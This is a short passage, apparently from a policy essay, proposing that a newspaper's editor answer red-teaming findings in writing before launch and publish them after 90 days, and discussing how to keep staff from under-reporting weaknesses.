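A duty to answer findings, like the one after a Digital Services Act audit, would be easier to accept. The newspaper's editor could keep the final decision but have to reply in writing to every serious finding before launch, and the team could publish the findings and replies after 90 days. Staff may report less if their findings become evidence against the company. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning that people share less about weaknesses when they mistake red teaming for an audit. The newspaper can reduce that risk by holding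 the editor responsible for the replies and never counting a long list of findings against the engineers.
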